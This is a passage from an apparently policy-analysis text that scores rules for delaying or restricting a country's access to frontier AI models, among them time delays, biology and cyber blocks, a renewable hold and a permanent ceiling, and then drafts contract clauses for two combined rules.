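| 4. Delay with a biology block | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Renewable hold | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

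The plain delay gets the top score for predictability because the recipient knows each model's delivery date on the day the model is released. A biology block scores one point lower because the supplier can redraw the boundary, as Anthropic did within two months. Domain blocks lose another point because two boundaries can move and because a failure may deprive the recipient of the whole model, as happened with Fable 5 in June. C could arrive at month 24, 36 or 48 under the renewable hold, but no later. Under the permanent ceiling, whether the recipient ever gets another model depends on a test result.

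The permanent ceiling scores 4 for safety because it withholds every hazard that the testers find. It falls short of 5 because it immediately releases the hazards they miss and keeps cyber tools from defenders. The delay with a biology block also scores 4, since it allows time to repair software and doesn't depend on anyone spotting the biology hazard, but it would be less valuable if open-weight models were only a short time behind the frontier.

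The protection from domain blocks depends on how often they fail, and the blocks also leave hospitals poorly defended. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack under its standard safeguards, compared with 92 per cent for defenders with Daybreak Blue access. The renewable hold gives a country up to three years to build disease surveillance and stockpiles, but the biology hazard still arrives when the hold ends. Under the plain delay, it arrives at month 24 regardless of what anyone has learned by then.

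Verifying a plain delay mostly means comparing two dates, although the recipient cannot see when the supplier's own staff began using a model. The two rules that include blocks each score 3 because the recipient can count refusals of its own honest requests but needs specialists to find out what harmful help the blocks miss. The renewable hold requires an outside evaluator for each held model. It scores above the permanent ceiling because the supplier has to explain each renewal and eventually stop renewing.

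Domain blocks should be the easiest rule to accept, since most of the recipient's economy has the newest model from the first day. They score below 5 because the country has to rely on the supplier's servers.

The plain delay treats every model alike, but holds all industries to half the frontier score. The renewable hold gets the same mark because it starts well and requires the supplier to give reasons, which governments don't always do. When Washington began restoring access to selected organisations, the German broadcaster DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them. Under the delay with a biology block, the recipient waits as long as under the plain delay but gets less. Under the permanent ceiling, it gets nothing new after month 6.

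Adding up the rows would rank the plain delay first, with 14 points, but it is the only rule certain to give recipients C's biology capabilities by month 24. A supplier worried about pandemics should not let the convenient schedule outweigh that risk.

### Clauses for the two combined rules

Written out, the delay with a biology block can be a little kinder than the bare rule in the example:

> The Supplier shall give the Recipient network access to each model twelve months after its commercial release. From that day, any user may use the model to find and fix software flaws, and nominated security teams may also use it to build and run attacks on systems they have permission to test. The Supplier shall block the biology tasks in Annex C in every model, whatever its age or test results, and shall answer blocked requests with the best model already supplied that the Evaluator has found to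 be below the biology threshold. If a block fails, the Supplier may suspend the affected domain until it has repaired the block, but shall keep the rest of the model available.

Paragraph 2 opens up cyber work in steps, as suppliers already do. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but keeps a wide safety margin around riskier cyber work. Some critics will say twelve months is too soon to let anyone build attacks, and a supplier could ask for the nominated teams to wait longer.

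Under paragraph 3, the virologist would get B at month 30 instead of nothing. But a missed test would let C answer biology requests from month 24. A supplier that found this too risky could require two evaluators to agree before a model takes on blocked requests, or drop paragraph 3's second sentence and accept that virologists get no help.

For the renewable hold, the clause has to say who can object to a renewal and what happens when the last one runs out:

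> 1. The Supplier shall provide each model below both thresholds in Annex A on the day of its commercial release.
>
> 2. The Supplier shall hold any other model for twelve months. It may ask the Joint Panel to renew the hold twice, for up to twelve months each time.
>
> 3. Each request shall reach the Panel sixty days before the hold ends. In it, the Supplier shall state the danger, the evidence for it, the missing protection and the date by which the Supplier expects that protection to exist.
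>
> 4. If the Panel has not approved a renewal when the hold ends, the Supplier shall provide the model.
>
> 5. When a model above the biology threshold leaves its hold, the Supplier shall block the tasks in Annex C until the Panel finds that the danger has passed.

Under the rule in the example, the recipient eventually gets C with nothing blocked. Paragraph 5 instead keeps C's hazardous biology capabilities blocked after the hold ends, since that hazard doesn't fade with age. The block also gives the Panel less reason to renew the hold. If biology is the only remaining worry about C, the Panel can let the hold lapse at month 24, and the recipient's tax office and power stations can have the model two years earlier than they might have otherwise.
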